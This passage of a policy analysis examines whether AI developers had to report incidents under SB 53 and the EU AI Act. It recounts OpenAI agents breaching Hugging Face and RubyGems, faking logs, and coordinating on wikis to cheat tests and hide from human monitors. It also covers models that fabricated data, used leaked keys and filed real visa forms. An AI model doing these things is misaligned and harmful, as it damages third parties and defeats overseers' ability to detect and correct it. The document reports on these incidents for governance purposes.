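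The faked logs also bear on catastrophic risk, because a developer that cannot trust its records will take longer to notice the next escape. OpenAI called the incident "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and wrote of "a critical shift in the security landscape". After describing it in those terms, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the incident is weak evidence of future danger. Still, the statutory test is a risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and a court could reasonably find that a theft of test answers does not demonstrate one.

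If the faked logs did make the incident meet the definition, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI learned of them, which could have been weeks after 20 July. The deadline would then have fallen in August or later, although Hugging Face had stopped the attack in mid-July.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after the developer has established that an event involved deception or revealed a greater danger, which often takes an investigation. In July they listed what the public still needed to know, including how long the breach had gone undetected and whether OpenAI had seen similar events before. OpenAI voluntarily answered both questions in August, although the SB 53 form includes neither.

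They object more to the trigger than to the deadline. For events like this one, they would accept a more relaxed timetable, with a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency. That timetable suits the period after 20 July, when there was little left for the state to stop, but it would not have suited the week after 5 July.

KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI was not required to do this, and California cannot count on every developer to do the same. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI has since called for a stronger law.

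### A research model that was never released

The EU rules do not require an injury, so the dispute there is about whether they cover the model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, combines this exclusion with the definition of a provider as a company that places a model on the market. It argues that providers' duties, including incident reporting, assume the model has been released, although it sees some room for interpretation.

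OpenAI describes the research model as a prototype it did not intend to release. On this reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the model's attacks, however many companies it attacked. Constantin (2026) raised the same doubt in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* on the day OpenAI published its report.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue instead that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be.

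GPT-5.6 Sol is the best reason to think they are right about July. Its agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's production servers, and one agent copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. OpenAI's report describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available. If it was on the EU market by July, the exclusion for models not yet on the market does not apply to it.

GPT-5.6 ran in the test without the filters and other safeguards that customers get. OpenAI could argue that this was therefore not the product it sells, but the Act's distinction between models and systems weakens that argument. Removing a filter changes the system, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was still GPT-5.6.

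The research model did most of the damage, so an incident report limited to GPT-5.6 would have left out most of it. The Code does not require GPT-5.6 to have acted alone. Even a report about GPT-5.6 would have had to include the research model in its chain of events, because the two models' agents shared stolen credentials and techniques.

The case for a duty to report would be much weaker if the research model had acted alone. Recital 115 mentions incidents caused by a model's "development", which might cover a model that its maker later releases, but it is hard to stretch a recital to cover a prototype that will never reach the market. The Commission's right to a report would then have depended on which of OpenAI's models was running, even though Hugging Face's losses would have been the same.

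Excluding research makes sense while a prototype is in a sealed laboratory, because it endangers nobody there and having to document every experiment would burden researchers for little benefit. That reasoning no longer holds once the prototype is operating on another company's servers.

The damage also has to be serious enough, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article about a separate OpenAI incident, notes that the Act is not entirely clear about the threshold. Stolen credentials and private code could count as serious harm to property, though the Act does not say so. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is more definite because it lists cyberattacks. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its initial report was due by 25 July.

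### What the Commission learned and asked

OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch. Whether the disclosure satisfied the Code depends on when OpenAI made it and whether it covered the seven points that an initial report must contain. An informal briefing by 25 July would have served as a warning, but might not have fulfilled the duty to report.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, the AI Office later judged that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The Office questioned Anthropic because a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

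The Commission first reacted publicly on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect. Senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Huxiu reports that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers and focused on systemic risk.

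By 9 October the Commission was also seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Its scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents the same day (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that in its first requests the Commission asked companies, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

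The questions became more specific during the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

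An initial report under the Code should contain some of this information, such as who suffered the harm and what the company has done about it. If OpenAI had owed such a report and filed a complete one by 25 July, the Commission would have had a first answer on Hugging Face about 11 weeks before the October requests. It would still have had to ask about other incidents and OpenAI's later safety changes, but officials would have started from a report covering a fixed list of items instead of whatever the companies had chosen to share.

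In November a group of civil society organisations urged EU leaders to follow the requests with stronger measures where necessary, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

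An investigation need not settle whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would breach a different duty. Legal experts doubt this argument too, since both companies' incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Commission might answer that OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 and therefore had to assess that model's risks wherever it was running. If the investigation opens in January, it will begin about six months after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

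## The German wiki and RubyGems incidents

Hugging Face announced the July intrusion within days, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own records. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents had already disrupted two smaller targets: DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and RubyGems, a public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. People at both sites noticed the trouble quickly, but outside researchers did not publish the evidence linking it to OpenAI until September. A reporting deadline works only if the developer notices an incident and recognises what it is.

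### Two months on a dormant wiki

Few people still used DseWiki, but anyone could edit it. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. They were answering test questions and were not supposed to write anything on the public internet. On the wiki they exchanged answers and advice on cheating, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding from human monitors. AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports a total of about 18,000 messages.

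The wiki's moderator noticed the first spam on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026). By 16 June the agents were making thousands of edits a week. The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. The moderator could not contain the problem, because only the company running the agents could stop them.

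Researchers from Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

### What OpenAI knew

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Four people also told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at the broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal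 team had discouraged investigation, and said the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

None of this gives an exact date for OpenAI's discovery of the agents, and the company has not supplied one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI did not say in its public statement what it had known or when. She also reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers concluded that employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. Since the activity lasted about two months, that would put the discovery around July. However, Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, which would also fit a later discovery.

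The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concludes that no existing monitoring caught the agents and that outsiders, not OpenAI, found them. That is hard to reconcile with the Reuters account that the article cites. If Reuters is right, OpenAI detected the activity before the researchers did, though perhaps late. OpenAI then failed either to recognise that the incident might need reporting or to decide to report it.

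### An incident report without a date

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, told reporters on Monday 7 September, "We have indeed received an incident report." He would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

The date matters because judging whether a company reported "without undue delay" requires comparing when it knew with when it reported. If OpenAI learned of the wiki on 14 August, a report on 19 August would have met even the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. A report on 6 September, two days after Reuters published its story, would have come 23 days after the discovery, later than any deadline in the Code allows, and would suggest that the company reported because of the news coverage. The Commission knows when the report arrived and can ask OpenAI when it learned of the incident, but the public cannot tell whether the EU rules made the company report any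 sooner.

A report in September would have come too late to help the moderator of DseWiki, but it could still have helped other sites. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published on 9 September, reports that independent investigators described similar messages on more than ten other websites. One counted 18 and Nightingale counted 23, though Reuters could not verify every claim. The sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a schoolteacher and link shorteners run by two universities. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

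Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not, but Regnier's recorded statement is better evidence, and it indicates that some report arrived. Both accounts could be true if the document was not a formal report under Article 55. The Next Web points out that nobody has said which obligation OpenAI filed it under.

### Why none of the Code's deadlines fits

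The wiki incident killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. It took up many of the moderator's evenings, but that hardly counts as serious harm to property or health. According to The Next Web, no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without demonstrated damage.

The closest category is a serious cybersecurity breach. The researchers found attempts to tamper with the website itself, and Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that this was attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed his description. Even if Olejnik is right, a failed attempt on a hobby site is probably not serious enough for the five-day deadline. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a model OpenAI had released, because neither the company nor the Commission has said publicly.

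If the incident was not serious in the legal sense, OpenAI's report was voluntary and had no deadline. The missing date would then matter for judging how open the company was, but not whether it broke the law.

SB 53's deception category comes closest to covering the agents' behavior, because they advised one another on how to avoid human monitoring, but agents sharing test answers are weak evidence of a greater catastrophic risk. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) find that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover these events.

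Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. It is unclear whether the company told the EU about the wiki while it would not tell Congress, because the date the EU received the report is unknown.

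### The attack on RubyGems

The RubyGems incident looked much more like a cyberattack. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reconstructed it from the packages that the agents had uploaded:

- 5 May: An agent uploads the first package.
- 11–12 May: Agents submit more than 2,000 packages. On the second day, RubyGems stops accepting new users.
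- 13 May: RubyGems reports that the flood has stopped and removes more than 500 malicious packages.
- 16 May: New users can register again.
- 26–27 May: Agents publish five more packages.
- 18 June: Agents upload another 83.

The agents also tried to steal users' API keys, codes that let software act on behalf of an account. The researchers do not know whether the agents succeeded. RubyGems fixed the weakness more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently.

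RubyGems therefore detected the flood by 12 May and contained it within about a day, but did not know who was responsible. Security companies studied the packages in May and could not explain them, because most of the packages collected public information from British local government websites. Investigators normally look for what an attacker stands to gain, but these agents seem to have had no criminal motive and to have been looking up answers for a task.

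Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, which hinted at OpenAI but proved little, since anyone can choose a name. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2026) finds it more convincing that the agents had fetched the same sort of files, in similar ways, as the agents on the German wikis. OpenAI had by then acknowledged the wiki agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller first spotted the likely connection, and the researchers published their report on 11 September. If OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident in August, RubyGems might have learned weeks earlier who had attacked it.

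In another coincidence reported by Kitts and colleagues, the agents posted their first message on an internal OpenAI software repository on 12 May, the day RubyGems stopped accepting new users. OpenAI staff noticed agents passing messages to one another about two weeks later. RubyGems had evidence only of the outside attack, and OpenAI had evidence only of the agents' coordination. A warning in mid-May could have prompted OpenAI to investigate before the agents spent two months on the wikis, although it might equally have dismissed a complaint based on package names.

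According to Euractiv, OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI therefore accepted that its agents were involved but disputed how much harm they did.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report as of 18 September. If OpenAI first learned of the incident from the researchers on 11 September, a report on a serious cybersecurity breach was due by 16 September and one on serious property damage by 26 September.

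There is a reasonable case for the earlier date, because the agents tried to steal credentials and forced a widely used service to turn away new users for four days. OpenAI could answer that RubyGems recovered within a week and that nobody has shown that any keys were stolen. The Code does not specify how serious a breach must be, so the company has to judge its own agents' conduct.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly. That would explain the missing RubyGems report, but it would not easily explain a report on the wiki incident, where the agents did less damage. The informal contact with the AI Office was useful, but a formal report would also have required OpenAI to provide regular updates and analyze the cause.

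Willison was most troubled that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. He argues that the company either still could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and chose not to say. Better records would fix the first problem, but a company that already knows needs a reason to disclose an attack, such as a legal duty to tell the people it has harmed.

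### How long other disclosures took

OpenAI also knew about a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, which is the kind of delay staged reporting is meant to prevent.

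Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic found that a model it was testing had filed real visa applications with the US State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when the form did not load, it found the live government website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. It has also published a report on its models' breakouts.

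*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies whose incidents have raised concerns about models acting on their own and hacking websites.

The table lists the delays, with the Hugging Face breach for comparison. The delays are measured from different starting points, so they show rough scale and do not rank the companies.

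| Incident | Known dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Attack on 11 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July | 10 days from attack to OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovery | One month from discovery to notice |
| Google: three companies | Google told the public after a newspaper's enquiry | Nearly two months before public disclosure |
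| OpenAI: German wiki | First edit on 24 May; moderator noticed on 2 June; OpenAI reportedly knew weeks before researchers published on 4 September | About 15 weeks from first edit to publication |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | First package on 5 May; RubyGems noticed by 12 May; researchers published on 11 September | About 18 weeks from first package to publication |
| Anthropic: visa forms | Applications in May and August; public disclosure in October | About five months from the first applications |

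In the wiki and RubyGems cases, the people affected noticed within about nine days. Most of the remaining delay came before anyone publicly identified the source. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that part, because it would still have started only when OpenAI knew its agents were involved. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI already knew, and a firm deadline that applied to the incident could have brought the notice forward by weeks.

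According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and the organisations that agents broke into. GovAI sees this as a sign of important gaps, since several jurisdictions already require companies to report incidents.

### Misalignment or incident

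OpenAI called the wiki episode a case of misalignment, a term for AI systems failing to follow human intentions. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the July breach of Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, because the agents had compromised a platform. It later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven the intrusion.

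Both descriptions of the Hugging Face incident can be correct, because "misalignment" describes why a model acted and "security breach" describes what it did. But a company's security staff treat a breach as an emergency, while its alignment researchers may study unexpected behaviour for months, compare it with other examples and publish a paper. If only the researchers hear about an event, perhaps nobody will ask whether the company has to report it.

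A signatory that knows its model was involved in a serious incident legally has to report it on time, even if it labels the incident research. But officials may never learn that the reporting period has begun, particularly when the victim does not know whose agents were responsible.

SB 53 makes research and incidents even harder to separate, because its deception category describes a kind of misalignment. A research team could therefore discover a reportable event while studying a model's training, even with no breach and no outside victim.

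OpenAI's defence is that the industry had no agreed standard for disclosing misalignment. It said it was "past time" to define one, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company has a point about minor events, since neither SB 53 nor the Code has rules for agents that clutter a wiki. But the Code, which OpenAI signed, already covers serious incidents. The lack of a standard also does not explain why OpenAI left the wiki's host and RubyGems to learn the cause from other people.

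### OpenAI's disclosure framework

The promised framework appeared on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

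- Cases that are ready for disclosure: OpenAI publishes a report within 6 business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation: it publishes within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation: publication takes longer. This track will generally cover complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Under the framework, the preference is for openness when it is unclear how significant a case is. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. This option might have helped the staff who reportedly wanted a broader inquiry into the agents' activity.

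The framework's main advance on the two laws is that it covers events that cause no outside damage. Its faster tracks allow 6 and 12 business days, or at least 8 and 16 calendar days, which is roughly comparable to the legal deadlines. But the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents all involved third parties and would probably have gone on the slowest track. The deadlines are therefore firmer for incidents inside OpenAI than for those where someone outside may need a warning. The framework is also a commitment to inform the public, which doesn't replace contacting victims directly.

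According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published six cases with the framework, all from unreleased research models or training runs. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model used a leaked API key while looking for earnings figures, then made the figures up when it could not find them. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, 11 months before publication, while OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the previous six months. If both are accurate, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the first case, and the framework's timetable would not have shortened that delay.

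Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its voluntary step would inform shared standards and regulations. Chen attributed the incidents partly to models improving faster than OpenAI had expected and partly to inadequate security controls. Many security experts have emphasized the controls more, arguing that basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents.

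By 25 September, OpenAI was also reviewing its older records. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of third parties and was notifying more as its review found new cases. It began with cases where models may have bypassed security controls, interrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site. Much of what happened to DseWiki fits what OpenAI now calls "agent spam", meaning posts that agents leave on other people's sites and that may need cleaning up. The company warned that the review would take significant time and resources, so some site owners may still not know whose agents visited them in the spring.

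## Stolen model weights and fast-spreading harm

OpenAI was late in telling the owners of the wikis, but it could always stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled. A developer can't stop a copy of its model that someone runs elsewhere with stolen weights. A separate problem is that a harm can keep multiplying while the developer still has days left to report it.

### Why nobody can take back a copy

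A model's weights are stored as files, and a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. The developer's service keeps working, so the theft may go unnoticed for months. Meanwhile, the thief can run the model on other computers, change it and pass it on. If the police later seize a copy, they can't tell whether it was the only one, whereas a maker of infusion pumps knows how many it has sold.

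The thief may also get a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If someone stole the weights, safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers, would presumably stay on the company's servers.

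Anthropic has tested its models without such protection. In its assessment of chemical and biological risks, it wrote that without safeguards, an earlier version, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." A group that can break into a leading AI company and pay for the computers to run the stolen model is probably well resourced.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is a safeguard that remains in place when the weights are stolen, but whoever holds the weights can undo it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give the example of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA that excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers trained it further on data from 110 harmful human viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape the immune system.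 The researchers needed data and expertise, but not the cooperation of Evo 2's makers.

The developer also can't see how people use a stolen copy of the model. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic found and blocked five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. If those scientists had been running their own copies, Anthropic would have had no conversations to inspect and no accounts to block.

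### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its weights deliberately gives up the same control. It can delete its download page, but not the copies people have already made. Publication also has benefits, since researchers can examine the model and users can run it without sending their data to a company. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers see China's embrace of such models as closing its gap in AI capability with the United States. The models that developers cannot withdraw are therefore becoming more capable.

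Some people work to make it impossible to withdraw published models. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers them as torrents, which users download from one another instead of from a central server. The site advertises links "that can never be taken down". This slogan is exaggerated, since a torrent disappears if everyone stops sharing it, but a court order against one company would not remove the other copies.

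Stolen or leaked weights can spread in the same way. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online as a torrent. LLaMA was far too small to fall under either reporting duty today.

Developers can't recall model weights once they publish them, so they have to look for dangerous abilities beforehand. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the company ran before releasing Beam. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, a competing model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

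Comparing a new model with one already available is sensible because it measures what the release would add. But a trial this small could easily miss a real danger, and a company that published weights based on it could not correct the mistake. Larger evaluations have limits too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but he is not convinced that Anthropic's methods will catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If Anthropic misjudges a model on its own servers, however, it can add a filter the next day.

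### When a theft has to be reported

If nobody has yet used stolen weights to hurt anyone, only the Code requires a report, within five days. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, which may include an intruder opening the files but failing to download them. A report in that case could arrive before the weights are taken, though the Code would require one only if the breach were serious.

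Two episodes from 2026 came close to theft of model weights, though neither was clearly a theft. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that outsiders gained access to Mythos in April, reportedly by guessing its location. If outsiders can only send questions to a model on its maker's servers, the maker can cut them off by closing the security gap, but it can't do that to a thief who has the weights.

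The other episode concerned distillation, in which a company puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The firms did not need the weights, so the episode probably falls outside the Code's definition of exfiltration. But the developers whose models were queried cannot take back what the firms' models have learned.

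In a hypothetical case, an intruder copies a current frontier model's weights on 1 March, and the developer discovers the theft on 20 March. The Code requires the developer to report the theft to the AI Office by 25 March, but SB 53 does not yet require a report.

In October, someone uses a stolen copy to attack a factory's control system, and a machine injures a worker. The attacker runs the model on private computers, so the developer has no record of the attack. On 10 December the police find the copy on a suspect's computer and tell the developer about the injury. The theft now fits SB 53's definition, and the developer has until 25 December to report it to OES. California would receive its report nine months after the EU, and would receive none if the police never found the copy.

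SB 53's category for stolen weights would not apply if the developer had published the weights itself, because nobody would have needed unauthorised access to them. The injury would then be reportable only if it fitted another category, such as loss of control. The EU duty does not depend on how the attacker obtained the model, but the developer would still have to learn that its model was involved.

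The Code's glossary loosely defines an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. An incident can therefore count as resolved even if the harm can't be repaired. A developer might close its network, strengthen its security and declare the theft resolved while the thief still has the weights. It would still have to submit a final report, but it would no longer have to send regular updates. The stolen copy could remain dangerous for years, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask for further updates.

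### What an early report can still do

An early report gives the police a better chance of finding the thief. In the first days, the intruder may still be inside the developer's network, or the only stolen copy may be on a rented server that the police can seize. Each further copy makes complete recovery less likely. An arrest months later may still prevent another theft, but copies of the weights could remain.

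A report can also help people who have not been attacked yet. If the thief got in through a flaw in widely used software, other AI companies need to check for the same flaw. Hospitals, banks and power companies can fix known weaknesses before somebody uses the stolen model to find them. The developer can let them search their own systems with the same model, as Anthropic does for the organisations it admits to its Mythos programme. Officials can also warn the whole industry, as American officials did when they told it which firms to watch in their warning about distillation.

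Preparation is harder for biological threats. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, making genetic material to order, as a control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. A warning could lead synthesis companies to examine orders more closely. But they have often screened orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and AI can help redesign a dangerous sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but functions the same way.

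These measures reduce what the thief can do with the model, and some of them work better as time passes. Newer models will overtake the stolen one, and defenders will repair many of the flaws it could have exploited. But knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus goes out of date more slowly. A report does not recover the weights, restore their safeguards or reveal how many copies exist.

Preventing theft therefore matters more than responding quickly afterwards. The Code's glossary describes the non-state outsiders that signatories should have in mind as a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation. This description fits a serious criminal gang, but a large state's intelligence service could spend far more.

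### Harm that doubles while the clock runs

Stolen weights are lost all at once, while an infectious disease does more damage with each day of delay. The early growth of an outbreak follows a simple formula:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Here N0 is the number of infections at the start, t is the time that has passed, and d is the doubling time. The table applies the formula to an imaginary outbreak that doubles every three days and has infected 100 people when the reporting period begins. It does not predict how any particular disease would spread.

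| Time since the start of the clock | Growth | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.3-fold | 126 |
| 2 days | 1.6-fold | 159 |
| 5 days | 3.2-fold | 317 |
| 10 days | 10-fold | 1,008 |
| 15 days | 32-fold | 3,200 |

Of the Code's deadlines, only the last two in the table would normally apply to an outbreak.

Waiting 15 days instead of five triples the number of injuries from a faulty pump that injures two patients a week, but in this outbreak it multiplies infections by ten. The formula holds only while nearly everyone is still susceptible and people behave as usual, because growth slows once many people are immune or stay at home.

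Growth before the reporting clock starts matters just as much. An infected person may feel well for days, and doctors may at first mistake the disease for a familiar one. If the outbreak takes 12 days to recognise, infections will already have grown 16-fold. A further 15 days brings the total growth to 512-fold. Detecting the outbreak a day sooner reduces the final number of infections by about a fifth, the same as reporting it a day sooner.

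The developer might learn of its model's role much later, or never. A virus carries no record of the chatbot that helped someone make it. Investigators would have to suspect that a person had created the virus, then find that person, then find the conversations, which the developer might have deleted by then. Under both sets of rules, the reporting period starts only when the developer knows enough about the incident, so it might begin after the outbreak had ended.

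SB 53's catastrophic threshold could add another delay. If the model only gave expert advice to a user, the incident would normally not be reportable until the number of deaths and serious injuries passed 50. If serious illness counts as serious injury, and ten people are seriously ill, a number that doubles every three days would take about a week to pass 50. During that week the developer might know what its model had done and still have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

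A warning would help most before anyone releases the virus. Someone planning to make the virus has to order materials, set up a laboratory and get the procedure to work, which could take weeks or months. A report during that time could lead the police to the person before an outbreak began. As with the planned nerve agent attack, neither SB 53 nor the Code would generally require a report at that stage.

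It remains uncertain how likely AI is to help start an outbreak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt steps that model making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, but so few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models also dated from mid-2025, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found consequential mistakes in the conversations that 2026 models no longer make. AI already helps novices substantially on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

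### The Slammer worm

Software can spread far faster than a disease. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone opening a file. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, and that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection becomes more than 130 within a minute.

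*Inside the Slammer Worm*, by the same researchers, reconstructs the attack. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and fitted into a single packet, the small unit in which computers send data. Earlier worms had to contact a machine and wait for its answer before attacking. Slammer sent itself to random internet addresses without waiting, so only the speed of the infected machine's connection limited how fast it could spread. Within about three minutes, infected machines were trying a total of more than 55 million addresses a second. By then the worm's own traffic had filled parts of the network, which slowed its growth.

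Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It carried no instructions to destroy anything, but the traffic it created led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

People responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites had begun to block the worm's traffic. This was easy because few essential services needed the channel Slammer used. The blocking relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it "did nothing to limit the worm's spread" because nearly all the susceptible machines were already infected.

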